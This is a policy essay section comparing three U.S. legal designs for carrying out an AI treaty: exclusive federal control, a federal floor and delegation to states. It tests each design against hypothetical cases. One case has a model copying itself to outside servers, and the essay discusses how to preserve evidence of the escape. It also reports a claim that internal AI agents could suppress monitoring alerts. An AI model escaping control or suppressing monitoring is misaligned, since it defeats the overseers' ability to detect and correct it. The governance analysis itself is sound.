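### A federal authority that stops acting

Suppose a President who dislikes the treaty takes office in January 2029 but does not withdraw from it. The new head of the federal AI office leaves posts vacant and stops forwarding incident reports. In March a developer loses control of a model and sends the office a report on time, but nobody reads it.

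Under exclusive federal control, if the responsible agency fails to act, the United States misses its treaty deadline and no other regulator has a right to the report. A court can order an agency to perform a specific statutory duty, but the case could take months, and a state would first have to show that the failure had harmed it. Even if state attorneys general received copies of the reports, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, they could not give notice under the treaty.

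Under a federal floor, the United States misses the deadline too. But California and New York could require their own reports, investigate the incident and penalise the developer. They would also keep records that a later administration could use to correct the country's declarations.

If Congress chose to delegate, approved states could likewise keep regulating under their own laws. A hostile federal office might respond by withdrawing its approval, so the statute should require it to give reasons and hold a hearing first. Developers in states without approval would have no working supervisor.

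Supporters of a federal regulator can fairly reply, as Bullock argues, that a federal statute is worth having even if the officials in charge neglect it at first, because their views can change. He describes an administration that dismissed national security risks from AI for months, then changed its attitude after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. States can lose interest too. A future governor of New York could leave DIGIT, the state's new AI office, without staff. Under a federal floor, a developer in New York would escape supervision only if both governments stopped acting at the same time.

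### A state order that could destroy evidence

In the second case, a model copies itself to outside servers on a Monday. By Wednesday California has the emergency powers its officials recommended, and it orders the developer to shut the model down, delete the escaped copies and retrain the original. Treaty inspectors arrive on Friday to find out how the model escaped.

Each part of this order would affect the evidence differently. Stopping the model leaves its weights intact, because they are stored in files, but it can erase the working memory of running agents. Retraining changes the weights, so the inspectors could no longer test the model that escaped unless the developer had saved a copy. Deleting the outside copies could remove the only record of what they did. The developer's logs might not replace that record. According to California's complaint, as summarised in *California sues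 OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts.

The state still has a good reason to act quickly, because nobody should leave a dangerous model running for two days so that inspectors can watch it. The sensible order is to stop the model at once, then save the contents of its memory and keep sealed copies of the weights and logs. Inspectors could later run a copy of the weights on an isolated computer.

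The clearest advantage of exclusive federal control is that one government would make that decision. But it would not remove every conflict. California is suing OpenAI under general laws, and its attorney general wants a judge to order the company to change its practices. In a similar case, a judge could order a developer to destroy a model even if Congress had displaced every state law on frontier AI. Federal agencies could also disagree, although the President could settle that dispute.

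With a federal floor, a state deletion order would have to yield if federal law required the developer to preserve the model, because the developer could not obey both. But a court might need days to confirm this, and the developer might delete the files in the meantime for fear of a state penalty. The statute should therefore allow states to stop a model but not to require anyone to alter or destroy it until the national authority agrees. It should also protect developers from state penalties when they follow the national authority's instructions.

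Delegation offers a further safeguard, because the federal regulator could refuse to approve a state's programme until the state had accepted and practised a written procedure for preserving evidence. That condition would bind only states that wanted approval, so the statute itself would have to cover orders from courts and from states that did not seek it.

### A developer that leaves California

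In the third case, a developer moves its head office and research staff from San Francisco to Nevada, which has no frontier AI law. The developer keeps selling its models throughout the country.

After the move, the company would still be subject to some of the laws it hoped to avoid. State senator Scott Wiener made this point about his 2024 bill, SB 1047, which would have applied to any company doing business in California, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. New York's law likewise covers models that a company deploys in the state, wherever it trained them. The developer could challenge such laws for regulating conduct in other states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court let California set minimum standards for the treatment of pigs whose meat is sold there, even though most of the farms are in other states.

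State laws leave a gap for models that the company does not sell. A prototype that staff develop and use only in Nevada might have no connection with New York, in which case the RAISE Act would not cover it. California would have a weaker claim to regulate the prototype than a product sold to its residents, and employees in Nevada might not be able to rely on California's whistleblower protections. Even where state law did apply, investigators would take longer to obtain documents and witnesses from Nevada. Bullock doubts that a financial regulator in New York can supervise a Californian software company as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

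Under exclusive federal control, the move would make no legal difference, because the same office would still supervise the prototype. Under a federal floor, the company would have the same federal duties in Nevada, and only stricter state rules on unreleased models might cease to apply. If California required auditors to work inside laboratories and Congress did not, the company could avoid the auditors by moving, but it would still face treaty inspections.

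Delegation would require a handover. California would send its files to the federal regulator, which would then need enough staff to take over supervision of a complicated company at short notice. Developers might also look for the most lenient approved state. The federal regulator could discourage this by reviewing state programmes more often than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose four-year cycle would be far too slow for AI.

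### Comparing the designs

The table compares the three designs before Congress adds any of the safeguards suggested above.

| Case | Exclusive federal control | Federal floor | Delegation to approved states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The federal authority stops acting | The treaty notice fails, and no state has a right to the report | The treaty notice fails, but states can still require reports, investigate and impose penalties | The treaty notice fails, and approved states continue unless they lose approval |
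| A state order threatens evidence | One government decides, though state courts can still issue orders under general law | The developer may face contradictory orders until a court rules | The regulator can make preservation a condition of approval |
| A developer moves | No change | Federal duties continue, but stricter state rules may not reach unreleased models | The federal regulator takes over, if it has the staff |

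A federal floor is the best of the three for an AI treaty. Its main weakness, the conflicting order, is rare, and Congress can settle it in advance with a few sentences in the statute. Exclusive control's weakness is harder to fix, because no wording can make a reluctant office do its job well. Delegation might become attractive later, but it depends on a federal regulator with enough expertise to judge the states' work, and the United States doesn't yet have one.

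President Trump might veto a bill that sets a federal minimum and lets states go further. If a bill creating a federal regulator must preempt state law to be enacted, Congress could displace state reporting laws only while the federal office is working. Congress could require the office to publish each month how many incident reports it had received and how many treaty notices it had sent. If the office missed three months in a row, state reporting laws would take effect again.

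A missed publication date would be easier to prove in court than poor work by the office. An office could publish accurate numbers while neglecting the reports themselves, so the trigger should also cover repeated failures to send treaty notices on time. California and New York would need to keep a few trained staff and a working reporting portal, even in years when no company had to use them.
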